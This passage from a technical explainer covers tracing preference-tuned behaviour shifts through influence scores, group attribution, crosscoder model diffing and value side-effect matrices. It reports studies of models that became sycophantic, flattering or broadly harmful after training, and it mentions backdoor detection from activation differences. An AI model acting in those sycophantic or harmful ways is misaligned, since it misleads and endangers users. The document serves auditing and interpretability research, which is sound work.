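| Remove 12,000 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Remove 30,000 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Swap 3,000 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Swap 12,000 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| Swap 30,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 3.7 |

The activation method produced the lowest rates of harmful answers, cutting them by 63% when Xiao and Aranguri removed 30,000 pairs and by 78% when they swapped those pairs instead. Their table only partly supports their conclusion that it outperforms the alternatives. The gradient method was better when they removed only 3,000 pairs and much better when they swapped 12,000. Its best result from removal, 3.1%, is also within the margin of error of the activation method's 2.9%. The activation method has a clearer advantage in cost.

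Removing random pairs gave rates between 6.7% and 8.2%, a rough guide to how much the rate varies between retraining runs. Xiao and Aranguri's error bars, of about 0.2 to 0.5 points, cover only the variation between prompts. The large reductions are well outside the range for random removal, so the methods clearly found pairs that contributed to the behaviour. Most of the top-ranked pairs were harmful requests where the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused.

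Swapping 30,000 random pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful answers from 7.6% to 5.0%, so part of the 78% reduction from swapping probably comes from weakening DPO in general. Swapping that many also lowered the model's GSM8K score from 72.5% to about 68%, whichever way Xiao and Aranguri chose the pairs. Removing pairs did not clearly lower this score, so it is the safer way to check an attribution.

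The same vectors can also help find shifts that nobody was looking for. Xiao and Aranguri compared a random sample of user prompts with a random sample of training pairs and grouped the ones with similar patterns. This is how they first found the harmful behaviour. Other groups corresponded to heavier use of bold text and longer replies to greetings, both of which they confirmed by measuring the models' answers. A person still has to work out what the items in each group have in common.

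For a panel that asked for balance, the developer could build the probe from balanced and one-sided answers that the two arms gave to the same political prompts. The developer could then read the top-ranked pairs and retrain without them, alongside a control run that leaves out the same number of random pairs.

### What a high score leaves open

A developer cannot tell from a pair's high score why a panel member chose the preferred answer. The member may have liked its tone, for example. The features that Movva and colleagues' method extracts could help the developer describe what the top-ranked pairs have in common, but not determine why panel members chose the answers they did.

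The score also depends on the validation pairs that define the behaviour. If their examples of balanced answers are long, training pairs that favour length will also score highly. A high-scoring pair may not have been necessary for the shift, because the rest of the data may contain dozens like it. Removing it would then change almost nothing, even though the estimate of its influence was accurate.

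### Whose pairs moved the model

The obvious way to find out which group of raters moved the model is to add up the scores of each group's pairs:

$$S_g = \sum_{d \in g} s(d)$$

Larger groups tend to have larger totals, so it helps to report the average per pair too. If younger members supplied 1,500 pairs with an average score of 0.002 and older members supplied 500 with an average of 0.004, the totals are 3.0 and 2.0. The younger members' pairs had a larger total effect on the model, but the older members' pairs had twice the effect on average.

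Totals by group can also help explain why a panel seems to have had no effect. If one group's total is 3.0 and another's is −2.9, their choices shifted the behaviour strongly in opposite directions and nearly cancelled out. If both totals are close to zero, their choices contained little information about the behaviour. As with separate arms, the comparison is fair only if the groups rated the same pairs or random samples of them.

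Adding up scores assumes that each pair has the same effect whatever else is in the data. Suppose the younger members' pairs alone would raise the share of balanced answers by 4 points, as would the older members' pairs alone, but both together raise it by 5. Adding the separate effects gives 8 points, which is too high because the two groups of pairs have much the same effect on the model. For the same reason, leaving out either group lowers the share by only 1 point, and adding those two effects gives 2 points, which is too low.

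*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared sums of this kind with the effects of actual retraining on a range of datasets. The predicted effects correlated well with the real ones, but the errors in their size were often large. The paper also showed mathematically that a strong correlation isn't guaranteed. A sum may therefore be accurate enough to rank groups, but it isn't accurate enough to establish that older members caused 40% of a shift.

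Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for overlap. If $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla\ell(d_i)$ and $H_f$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$, their estimate of the change in $f$ from removing a group $S$ is

$$f(\theta_{D\setminus S}) - f(\theta_D) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla f^\top u_i + \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}u_i^\top H_f\,u_j$$

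The first part is the ordinary sum. The second has a term for every two examples in the group, which is large when both shift the model in similar ways. In all six combinations of dataset and model that Heo and colleagues tested, the two parts together ranked groups closer to their true order than the ordinary sum alone did. But the models were small classifiers, the largest a modest image network, and none was trained on preferences.

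The closest test for preference data is another of Xiao and Aranguri's experiments. The responses in OLMo 2's pairs came from 20 language models, and the researchers wanted to find which of these had contributed most to the harmful behaviour. For each model, they calculated the share of its chosen responses that fell in the top 3,000 pairs. They then removed every pair containing a response from any of the four models with the highest shares, and retrained. With the activation ranking, the rate of harmful answers fell from 7.6% to 2.3%. A variant that used the closest match among the 150 individual differences, instead of their mean, lowered it to 1.2%.

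This result appears to support attributing a shift to groups, but some of the drop may have come from removing so many pairs. The four models chosen by the activation ranking had supplied 26% of all chosen responses, so the experiment removed at least a quarter of the data. Even for the worst of the four, fewer than 2% of its chosen responses were in the top 3,000. Xiao and Aranguri don't report removing four models at random, which would show how much of the drop came from the amount of data removed.

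The judge model's ranking picked four different models, and removing those reduced the rate to 3.0%. The two reductions add up to 9.9 percentage points, more than the original 7.6%. This is partly because some pairs contained a response from each set of models, so both runs left them out, and chance may also have contributed. Neither experiment shows that its four models alone were responsible. Similarly, leaving out either of two groups of raters could remove most of a shift.

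The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the credit so that the shares add up to the total. It averages a group's effect over every order in which the groups could join the dataset. In the example with two age groups, each adds 4 points if it joins first and 1 point if it joins second, so each gets 2.5. But this normally requires training a model on every combination of groups, which means 1,023 training runs for ten groups.

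Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, reduce this to ten runs, one for each group. They show that if a model trains on one source after another, and each stage reaches its exact optimum, the results combine by simple addition:

$$\log \pi_S(y|x) = \log \pi_0(y|x) + \sum_{i\in S}\big[\log \pi_i(y|x) - \log \pi_0(y|x)\big] + c(x)$$

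Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi_i$ is the model trained only on source $i$, and $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. The formula predicts how a model trained on any combination of sources would compare two answers, and the developer can calculate the Shapley values from these predictions. The values depend on the measure the developer chooses, so a group could get most of the credit for balance and none for politeness.

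This shortcut describes sequential training, which can differ a lot from training on all the pairs at once. In the earlier calculation for panel A with $\beta = 0.1$, the log-odds of a balanced answer rose by 2.0 and the share reached 88%. Pooling panel A's data with data from a second panel that has the same preference would leave the optimum at 88%. Sequential training would add 2.0 twice, bringing the share to 98%. A developer who pooled the data but used the shortcut would therefore divide a rise of 4.0 between the panels, when pooled training raises the log-odds by only 2.0.

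Attributing a shift to one rater is harder still. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes a trained model's performance as "an aggregate, delayed, and noisy proxy" for any one rater's effort. No practical amount of retraining could check a rater's total if it were based on only two pairs out of 2,000. Totals for individual raters may help decide whose pairs to read first, but they would be a poor basis for paying or excluding anyone.

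None of these experiments compares summed scores for groups of human raters with the results of retraining without those raters. Splitting a panel into 20 random groups and retraining without each would be a weak test, because the average group would account for only 0.3 points of a six-point shift. A better test would rank the raters by their summed scores, then leave out the top fifth in one arm and a random fifth with the same number of pairs in the other. The developer could then compare the difference between the two arms with the difference predicted from the summed scores.

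## Comparing the insides of the two models

Comparing answers can reveal only the changes that some prompt brings out. If all the developer's prompts are political, the developer will miss a change in how arm A gives medical advice. Comparing the models' activations may reveal it, because training that changes a model's answers also changes the numbers it computes to produce them. Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing.

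Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suggest in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that model diffing could have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before the April 2025 update reached the public. Outsiders can't test this without access to both versions' activations, but the example is a good one because OpenAI had no sycophancy test at the time.

The other reason to look inside the models is to learn whether two shifts in behaviour share a cause. Suppose arm A's political answers are more balanced than arm B's, and its medical answers contain more warnings. Both shifts could come from a general increase in caution, or the model could have learned each separately from the panel's data. If removing one internal feature makes both shifts disappear, they probably share a cause, and the developer will find it hard to keep one without the other.

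### Subtracting one model's activations from the other's

The simplest method gives both arms the same texts, records their activations at one layer, and subtracts. For the token at position $j$, the average difference over a set of texts $D$ is

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big(h_j^A(x) - h_j^B(x)\big)$$

where $h_j^A(x)$ is arm A's activation vector. Both arms have to read the same text, or the difference will partly reflect what they read. They also need a common starting model, because two models trained separately from scratch can represent the same concept in unrelated directions.

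The result is a vector of a few thousand numbers, which still needs interpreting. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, combine three ways of doing this, which they call the Activation Difference Lens:

- The logit lens applies the model's own final step, which turns activations into a score for each possible next token, directly to the difference. The highest-scoring tokens hint at its meaning.
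- Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt made of repeated words, where the model would normally continue the pattern, and records which word it produces instead.
- Steering adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it writes, which exaggerates whatever the difference represents.

They tested the lens on 33 "model organisms", models that researchers had given a known peculiarity. Some had learned false facts about baking, some had been trained on bad medical or financial advice, and one had acquired a preference for cats. They ran the models on only the first five tokens of each of 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to these peculiarities. This keeps the compute low because, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, the models don't have to process the rest of the text.

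The differences were still easy to interpret. At the best position, 20% to 80% of each model's top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to its training topic. When the researchers steered the baking model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began describing how to bake cakes.

They then gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. With the results and five chances to question the models, GPT-5 identified at least the broad topic for 91% of them. Without the results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 chances. It did less well on details, reaching one of the top two grades on a five-point scale for 30% of the models with the results and 1% without them.

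The researchers suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking whatever it is reading. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the difference between the two models and replaced it with the corresponding part of the original model's activations. This made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training documents. It also made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the traces were overfitting.

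Mixing ordinary web text into the 40,000 training documents containing false facts removed most of the trace. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably, and when the numbers were equal, GPT-5 could no longer identify the topics reliably. In one small Llama model, mixing also weakened the false belief, so the trace may have weakened there partly because training had less effect. The researchers also report that broad fine-tuning, of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant, left little or no detectable trace.

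A panel's preference pairs usually cover many topics, and the developer may mix them with other data, so the average difference on random web text may show nothing. Averaging also shrinks any change confined to one subject. If arm A's activations move by 5 units along some direction on political text and not at all elsewhere, and 2% of the texts are political, the average moves by only 0.1. The developer should therefore calculate the difference separately for questions on each subject, such as politics or medicine, including subjects the panel never discussed.

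Other recent methods analyse the same kind of difference. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores the two models give to possible next tokens, again on unrelated text. When a model had been trained on two topics, the method could separate them, which would help a developer who suspects that a shift has two sources. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) investigates whether a network that describes single activations in words can also describe the difference between two models. This works only if subtracting one activation from another also subtracts its meaning, so the paper tests that assumption first.

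### Reading several arms with one set of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can break the difference between the two models into named features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes a small Gemma model separately on four tasks and analyses all four resulting models with the same existing SAE, trained on the original model. Because the SAE stays the same, any change in a feature's strength must come from the model.

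This suits a project with several arms. For example, a feature for hedged political statements might have an average strength of 1.0 in the starting model, 1.4 in panel A's model and 1.1 in panel B's, and these numbers can be compared directly. But the SAE has no feature for anything the starting model didn't represent. It may also describe the fine-tuned models less accurately than the starting model, so the developer should check how well it reconstructs each arm's activations.

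One remedy is to keep training the SAE in stages. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, the SAE trains first on activations from the original model on the new data, then from the fine-tuned model on the old data, and finally from the fine-tuned model on the new data. If a feature changes only when the SAE trains on the fine-tuned model, the change comes from the model and not just from the new texts.

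Researchers can also train an SAE on the differences themselves. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes an SAE whose input is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's. Movva and colleagues apply the same principle to preference pairs.

### Crosscoders and false unique features

A crosscoder learns a shared set of features for both models from scratch. For a text $x$, it approximates the two activations as

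$$h^A(x) \approx b^A + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^A, \qquad h^B(x) \approx b^B + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^B$$

Each feature has one strength $f_j(x)$ for both models but a separate direction in each. If only arm A uses feature $j$, then $d_j^B$ should shrink to zero, because it doesn't help to reconstruct arm B. The usual measure of this compares the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^A\| - \|d_j^B\|}{\max(\|d_j^A\|, \|d_j^B\|)}\right)$$

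It is 1 if only arm A uses the feature, 0 if only arm B does and 0.5 if both use it equally.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the training method can make features look unique to one model when they are not. The original crosscoder adds a penalty, $\lambda \sum_j f_j(\|d_j^A\| + \|d_j^B\|)$, to the reconstruction error to keep most feature strengths at zero. This penalty can cause the error in two ways.

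The penalty can make a feature that is weak in one model appear absent from it. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in arm A and 0.3 in arm B, and that $f_j = 1$ whenever it is present. For a true strength $a$, the length $w$ that minimises $(a-w)^2 + \lambda w$ is $w = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the lengths are 0.7 for arm A and 0 for arm B. $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ is then 1, so the feature appears to belong to arm A alone. Without the penalty, $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ would be 0.85.

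The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two features, one for each model. A shared feature with a length of 1 in both models adds 2 to the penalty (before multiplying by $\lambda$). Two separate features, each with a length of 1 in its own model, also add 2, so the penalty doesn't discourage the split. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind with identical directions.

Their test for false unique features, Latent Scaling, ignores arm B's direction and asks how much of arm A's direction is present in arm B's activations. For each model $M$, it finds the multiple $\beta_j^M$ of the feature that best fits the activations:

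$$\beta_j^M = \frac{\sum_x f_j(x)\; d_j^A\cdot h^M(x)}{\|d_j^A\|^2\,\sum_x f_j(x)^2}$$

The ratio $\beta_j^B/\beta_j^A$ is close to 0 for a feature that is really unique to arm A and close to 1 for one that both arms share. In the example above, it would be about 0.3 if other concepts didn't interfere.

Researchers compared a small Gemma model before and after its training as a chat assistant. The original crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model, but most failed a test of whether they really did. A version called BatchTopK had far fewer false ones. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest feature activations and sets the others to zero, instead of penalising the length of each feature's direction, so nothing pushes a weak direction to zero.

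Many of the surviving features were easy to name. One was active when the user stated something false, another when a question concerned the model's own feelings, and several responded to different reasons for refusing a request. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. A developer who runs a crosscoder only on web text would miss such features, so the texts should include conversations in the format the model normally uses.

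Even the better crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different texts. This matters for preference data because earlier research, which Minder and colleagues review, suggests that fine-tuning mostly adjusts what a model can already do. A panel that wants more balance is therefore more likely to change how often an existing feature is active than to create a new one. The fixed SAE may be a better choice because it measures each feature's strength separately in every arm.

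### Newer crosscoders

Two crosscoder designs from 2026 are meant to be more sensitive to differences between the two models. A crosscoder normally uses most of its features to represent what the models share, because that reduces reconstruction error most.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves 80% of the features for differences and adds a second error term, which measures how well those features alone predict one model's activations minus the other's. It also has each model write answers to 100,000 prompts, then runs both models on all the answers. This gives the crosscoder more text in which the effects of fine-tuning are likely to appear.

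Their method found a feature that could produce or suppress the trained behaviour in all ten model organisms they tried. An earlier design with reserved shared features did so in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in at most five. Each organism had been trained on something narrow, such as a set of false claims about a Kansas abortion vote.

Kassem and colleagues also ran a null comparison between two identical copies of a Llama model. On a scale where 0.5 means that both models use a feature equally, every feature reserved for differences scored between 0.492 and 0.506. This is reassuring, but the test was too easy because identical models have identical activations. Comparing arms that differ only in seed would be a better test, because a method designed to amplify small differences might turn some chance differences into features.

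Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder goes further by assigning each feature in advance to model A, model B or both. A feature assigned to one model can't help to reconstruct the other's activations. In tests on artificial data, where the concepts unique to each model were known, this method found more of them than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, in which missing a dangerous feature is worse than investigating a harmless one. The tradeoff is worse for someone reporting to a panel, who could credit the panel with a change that never happened.

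Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, they found a feature in Llama for American exceptionalism and several in Qwen for narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening the Llama feature made the model assert American superiority, and adjusting one of the Qwen features increased or decreased censorship on Chinese topics. With an ordinary crosscoder, they found only one broad, less distinct version of the Qwen features. Model diffing can therefore detect political differences that nobody specified beforehand. But different companies built these two models from scratch, and models from two arms that differ only in a panel's labels will be far more alike.

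### Word preferences and the value axis

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) describes the experiment closest to preference tuning. "Value" here is meant in the reinforcement learning sense of how likely the current course of action is to succeed, not in the moral sense.

Jiang and colleagues first looked for a direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B that represents this. A language model wrote 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and is told only whether each attempt succeeded. They took paragraphs in which the player had just worked out the rule, and for each one subtracted the average activation before the dash from the average after it. The mean of these differences is the value axis. Steering the model towards high value made it change its mind less often on mathematics problems and write code with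 fewer comments, as a more confident model might.

The researchers then used DPO to train 50 versions of the model, each to pick one target word from a short list. After training, the versions chose their target word 88% of the time, up from 27%. To see how training had changed the model internally, the researchers inserted each word on a list as the model's answer and measured the activation along the value axis. The target word scored highest 21% of the time before training and 36.2% afterwards. The rate rose in 44 of the 50 versions.

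Each version was run on ordinary sentences containing its preferred word and, as controls, on sentences containing the 49 words that the other versions preferred. The preferred word's value rose about 25 times as much as the control words' values, so the effect was specific to the word and not a general rise in confidence. A developer could copy this design by measuring a feature on the topics a panel rated and on matched topics it didn't rate.

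Preference training also affected an unrelated behaviour, how the models wrote code. When Jiang and colleagues told 20 of the versions to use their preferred word in naming the parts of a program, the code became shorter and had fewer comments. Control words made little difference, and versions trained to avoid a word wrote longer code when they had to use it. The shorter code and fewer comments could both come from a rise in confidence whenever the preferred word appears. A more direct test would remove the value axis from the activations while the model uses the word, and check whether the comments return.

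The internal measure is much less sensitive than the behaviour. The versions chose their preferred word 88% of the time, but the value axis ranked it first in barely more than a third of cases. The axis also doesn't measure liking. In a check on ten of the versions, the preferred word's value changed when the word appeared in the model's own answer, but hardly changed when it appeared in the user's message.

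The value axis may still be useful for studying political answers. Jiang and colleagues found that value was low for politically sensitive questions, such as whether Taiwan is part of China, and that Qwen did not show this pattern before it was trained as an assistant. If a panel asks for less evasion, the developer could use the axis to check whether its model has become more confident on such questions.

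### Adding and removing a feature

A feature can differ between the two models without causing the behavioural shift. The developer can test whether it is a cause by changing the feature directly and measuring the answers again.

One test is to add the feature's direction to arm B's activations and check whether arm B starts to behave like arm A. Kassem and colleagues did this with the original model from which one of their organisms was made. The model correctly disagreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but adding the feature made it agree. Such a result shows that the direction can produce the behaviour, but not that training produced it this way, because a model may be able to reach the same answer in several ways.

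The other test removes the difference from arm A. If $d$ is the direction, the matrix $P = dd^\top/\|d\|^2$ picks out the part of an activation that lies along it. The developer replaces that part of arm A's activation with arm B's and leaves everything else alone:

$$\tilde h^A = P\,h^B + (I-P)\,h^A$$

This is the same replacement that the researchers used to test the baking trace for overfitting.

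Suppose arm A gives balanced answers 55% of the time and arm B 40%, and the replacement lowers arm A's rate to 46%. The feature then accounts for 9 points of the 15-point difference, at least in this direction. Putting arm A's part into arm B might raise arm B's rate by only 5 points, because the feature may need other changes in arm A to have its full effect. The developer should report both figures.

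Any interference can disrupt a model, so these tests need a control direction. Random vectors are a poor choice because they may have almost no effect. *Narrow Finetuning* instead uses the difference between the base model's activations at two randomly chosen tokens, which the model is more likely to use. If replacing the part of arm A's activations along this direction also lowers balance by 8 points, the feature has little to do with the shift.

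Removing a feature often changes a model's behaviour less than adding it. For example, training on bad medical or financial advice can make a model harmful in general. Kassem and colleagues found that adding the feature linked to this harmfulness made the original model much more harmful, while subtracting it from the trained model reduced harmfulness by a smaller amount. They also found a second feature that controlled refusals, so the training seems to have changed harmfulness and refusal through separate directions.

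Older work on feedback training had weaker results. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, trained three small models to write text with positive sentiment, then used GPT-4 to pick out features related to that goal. Setting these features to zero lowered the average reward from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and left the third unchanged at 1.43. The features probably contributed, but most of what the models had learned must have been elsewhere.

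Crosscoders also miss a good deal. Minder and colleagues added chat features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the final predictions were from the chat model's. Using all the features closed 78% of the gap for the first few tokens of an answer, but only 59% over whole answers. The part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap over whole answers than the features did. A developer who finds no relevant feature therefore can't conclude that the arms are the same inside.

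### Broad, mild changes

Most of the successes above involve narrow training with a strong effect, such as training on thousands of documents about one false claim. A panel's preferences are usually spread over many subjects, and the labels from two panels may differ only slightly more than those from two samples of the same public. The mixing experiment suggests that even a strong trace can disappear when the training data is more varied.

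Open-ended searches have had some success with broad training. Crosscoders found meaningful features in chat training, although chat training changes a model far more than a panel would. Xiao and Aranguri's activation method also worked on a large, general preference dataset, but they confirmed the shifts it suggested by measuring the models' answers. Because a panel's effect is milder, it makes sense to start with a measured shift and look for the direction behind it, and to use open-ended searches as a source of ideas for new prompts.

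None of these studies compares models tuned on input from different groups of the public, and such a comparison may not have been published. Trying one with PRISM would take fairly few resources, because SAEs are public for some small models, including the Gemma model that *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* used. Researchers could train three models on each of two groups' ratings and compare the models' features.

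Testing every feature would produce many false findings. Suppose the SAE has 16,000 features. With three models in each arm, each feature has a 1 in 10 chance of completely separating the arms by luck, as in the earlier permutation test, so about 1,600 would pass. If the researchers trained three more models for each arm and required the same result in the same direction, about 80 would still pass. If they instead picked 20 features in advance, such as those concerned with hedging or political opinion, they would expect only 0.1 false findings after both rounds.

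They would also need to know how small a difference the method can detect. They could train one arm on the first group's ratings with every label reversed, then others with half or a tenth of the labels reversed, and see at what point the features stop differing from those of the original arm. If even the fully reversed arm's features look the same as the original's, they could conclude very little about the groups from finding no difference between the two groups' models.

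## Side effects on values the input did not address

A panel that asks only for balanced political answers may also change how a model gives medical advice. Balanced answers usually contain more qualifications than one-sided ones, so a model that learns from the panel's choices may start to qualify all its answers. This would be a side effect, a change in behaviour on a value that the input did not address.

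Side effects can come from the data, for instance if the balanced answers in the panel's pairs were also gentler. They can also come from the model, because the parameters that produce one behaviour help produce others. To a first approximation, the effect on another value is the dot product used in the influence score, with the target direction chosen to represent that value. Some values also conflict, so a model that becomes more honest about bad business plans will sometimes be less comforting to the people who wrote them.

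To measure a side effect, the developer keeps the same two arms but measures something other than balance. The control arms matter even more here, because some side effects come from training in general. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, used DPO to train eight open models on each of 15 values, such as empathy, privacy and humour. They took pairs from public datasets in which only one response expressed the value, and reversed the label if raters had rejected that response. Training on one value often increased related values, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on positive values also made the models safer.

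Training on any of the 15 values made the models sound more human, more validating and more sycophantic. Values as different as legality and deception had these effects, so the cause may be something all the training runs shared, such as the conversational style of the data. Comparing two trained models can help separate out such shared effects. Suppose flattery rises by 8 percentage points over the starting model after training on the panel's choices, and by 6 points after training on the usual raters' choices. Then only 2 of the 8 points are due to asking the panel instead of those raters.

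### Training on 49 values and measuring 66

The main difficulty is knowing which other values to measure. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained each model on a single value and measured how it changed on many others. The 66 values came from Anthropic's 2026 constitution and include keeping quiet about personal opinions on contested political topics, avoiding unrequested moralising, and giving urgent, specific help to someone in crisis.

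For DPO, the researchers used a judge model to label which response in each pair from six public preference datasets better followed each value. Of the 66 values, 49 had enough data, and each got 4,000 pairs that no other value used. Before DPO, the researchers trained each base model to follow instructions on 19,748 examples, filtered to remove any that touched on the 66 values. This kept the effects of learning to chat out of the comparison. For SFT, they generated 5,000 example conversations for each of the 66 values and trained the base models directly on them. In total, they trained 460 models from four Olmo and Qwen base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

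The test consisted of 11,188 scenarios in which two of the values call for different replies. In one, a gardener demands a definite yes or no about pruning roses before a frost, although advice conflicts. A judge model scored how well each reply supported each value. The model's adherence to a value is its average score, from 0 to 1, over the roughly 340 scenarios that involve that value.

Let $a$ be the adherence to value $v_2$ before training on value $v_1$, and $a'$ the adherence afterwards. The generalisation score is

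$$G(v_1,v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

The score divides a rise in adherence by the distance from the baseline to 1, and a fall by the distance from the baseline to 0. If adherence starts at 0.60 and rises to 0.70, the score is $0.10/0.40 = 0.25$. If it falls to 0.45, the score is $-0.15/0.60 = -0.25$. The score always lies between −1 and 1, but it can obscure the size of a change. A rise of 0.05 scores 0.5 from a baseline of 0.90 and only 0.1 from a baseline of 0.50, so the developer should also report the plain difference.

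The scores form a matrix with a row for each of the 49 trained values and a column for each of the 66 measured ones. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B with DPO, the average score was 0.33 on the target value and 0.18, ignoring direction, on the other values. Measured as a simple difference, adherence to the target rose by 17 points, and adherence to the other values moved by an average of 10 points. On both measures, the side effects were more than half as large as the intended effect. In the most extreme case, training on one value reduced adherence to another by 70 points.

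Between any two base models trained with the same method, the side effects had a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.94, which chance could not produce. Their average size alone could not rule out chance, because an average that ignores direction would be above zero even if all the side effects were noise. Between DPO and SFT, the correlation was only 0.58 to 0.69, but the two methods also used different data and starting points, so the algorithm may not be the reason. For a developer who wants to use someone else's results, a similar training method and similar data probably matter more than the same model family.

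Some of this agreement could come from side effects of any preference training, like the flattery that appeared whichever value Arora and colleagues trained. If nearly every row of the matrix shows an increase in the same column, the correlation between models will be high whatever the trained value was. Training another DPO arm on pairs drawn at random from the same datasets would show how much to subtract from each column.

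The matrix also can't show whether a side effect comes from the data or the model. No pair appeared in more than one value's training set, but the responses in a pair chosen for honesty may also differ in warmth. The scores therefore describe what happens after training on realistic data for a value, which is what a developer needs for a forecast.

### Predicting side effects before training

Few developers could train hundreds of models for each new panel, so Liu and colleagues tested five cheaper ways to predict the matrix. Each method represents values as vectors and predicts that training on one value will increase another more if their vectors point in similar directions.

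| Method | How it represents a value |
|---|---|
| Description | An embedding of the value's written definition |
| Example responses | The average embedding of responses that follow the value, minus that of responses that oppose it |
| Persona vector | The same subtraction, using the model's activations while it processes the responses |
| Gradient | The average direction in which the DPO loss would push the model's activations, given pairs of such responses |
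| Weight change | The parameters after fine-tuning on the responses that follow the value, minus those after fine-tuning on the ones that oppose it |

The researchers scored each method by the rank correlation between the similarities it computed and the actual side effects. Descriptions scored 0.05, barely better than guessing. Definitions of very different behaviours can have similar wording. For example, definitions of answering confidently and admitting uncertainty share many words, but training on the two could push a model in opposite directions. Embedding example responses worked much better, and the best activation-based methods reached 0.45.

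The highest possible score was about 0.89, because any similarity measure has to predict the same side effect in both directions between two values, and the actual effects can differ. For example, training on honesty may reduce comfort by more than training on comfort reduces honesty. A ceiling of 0.89 implies that the effects in the two directions have a correlation of roughly 0.6.

A correlation of 0.45 is good enough for choosing what to test. Suppose a panel has voted on one value, and the developer can measure only 13 of the other 65. If the predictions and the side effects follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, the 13 values predicted to rise most will include about five of the 13 that actually do. A random choice would include two or three. The developer would miss about eight, so the predictions can't replace testing. The 0.45 is also an average over many trained values, and the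 predictions may be less accurate for the one this panel voted on.

Persona vectors are a practical way to predict these side effects because they require no fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues computed them from responses that each base model was prompted to write for and against each value. Using the actual DPO training pairs instead gave no significant improvement, so a developer can make the prediction before the panel has met. The pattern of similarities between values was also much the same across all the models, with an average correlation of 0.84, so outsiders could use an open model as a rough substitute for a commercial one whose activations they can't see.

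Established theories of human values may be a poor guide to side effects in models. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) tests this by using prompts and sparse-autoencoder features to steer a model towards one value. It compares two causal graphs of how values affect each other, one derived from data and one that GPT-4o drew from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, such as security, achievement and conformity. The graph from data missed fewer of the changes that steering caused, but some changes it predicted did not appear, probably because steering also moved other values that cancelled them out.

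Panels often choose several values at once, and Liu and colleagues found that persona vectors help there too. They trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 random sets of six values. To test whether each model kept to its values under pressure, they inserted a reply that violated one of them into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and then had the user ask for more. Models trained on sets with more similar persona vectors recovered more often, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written definitions barely predicted recovery. A panel could therefore choose principles whose definitions look compatible and still produce a model that is easily pushed into violating them.

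### Tuning on survey ratings

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) found much smaller side effects when they tuned models on value surveys in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They wrote 594 short statements expressing Schwartz's ten values and asked three models to rate each one from 1 to 6. For each value in turn, they fine-tuned the models to rate that value's statements 1 and keep their original ratings for all the others. The table shows the average change on statements the models had not seen in training.

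| Model | Fall in target rating | Average movement of other ratings | Movement as a share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 2.57 | 0.18 | 7% |
| Falcon3 7B | 2.26 | 0.31 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.39 | 0.56 | 23% |

The equivalent share for Liu and colleagues' Qwen model is 59% (10 of 17 points). Much of the gap probably comes from the training data, since Nie and colleagues explicitly trained the other ratings to stay the same and Liu and colleagues' data did not constrain the other values.

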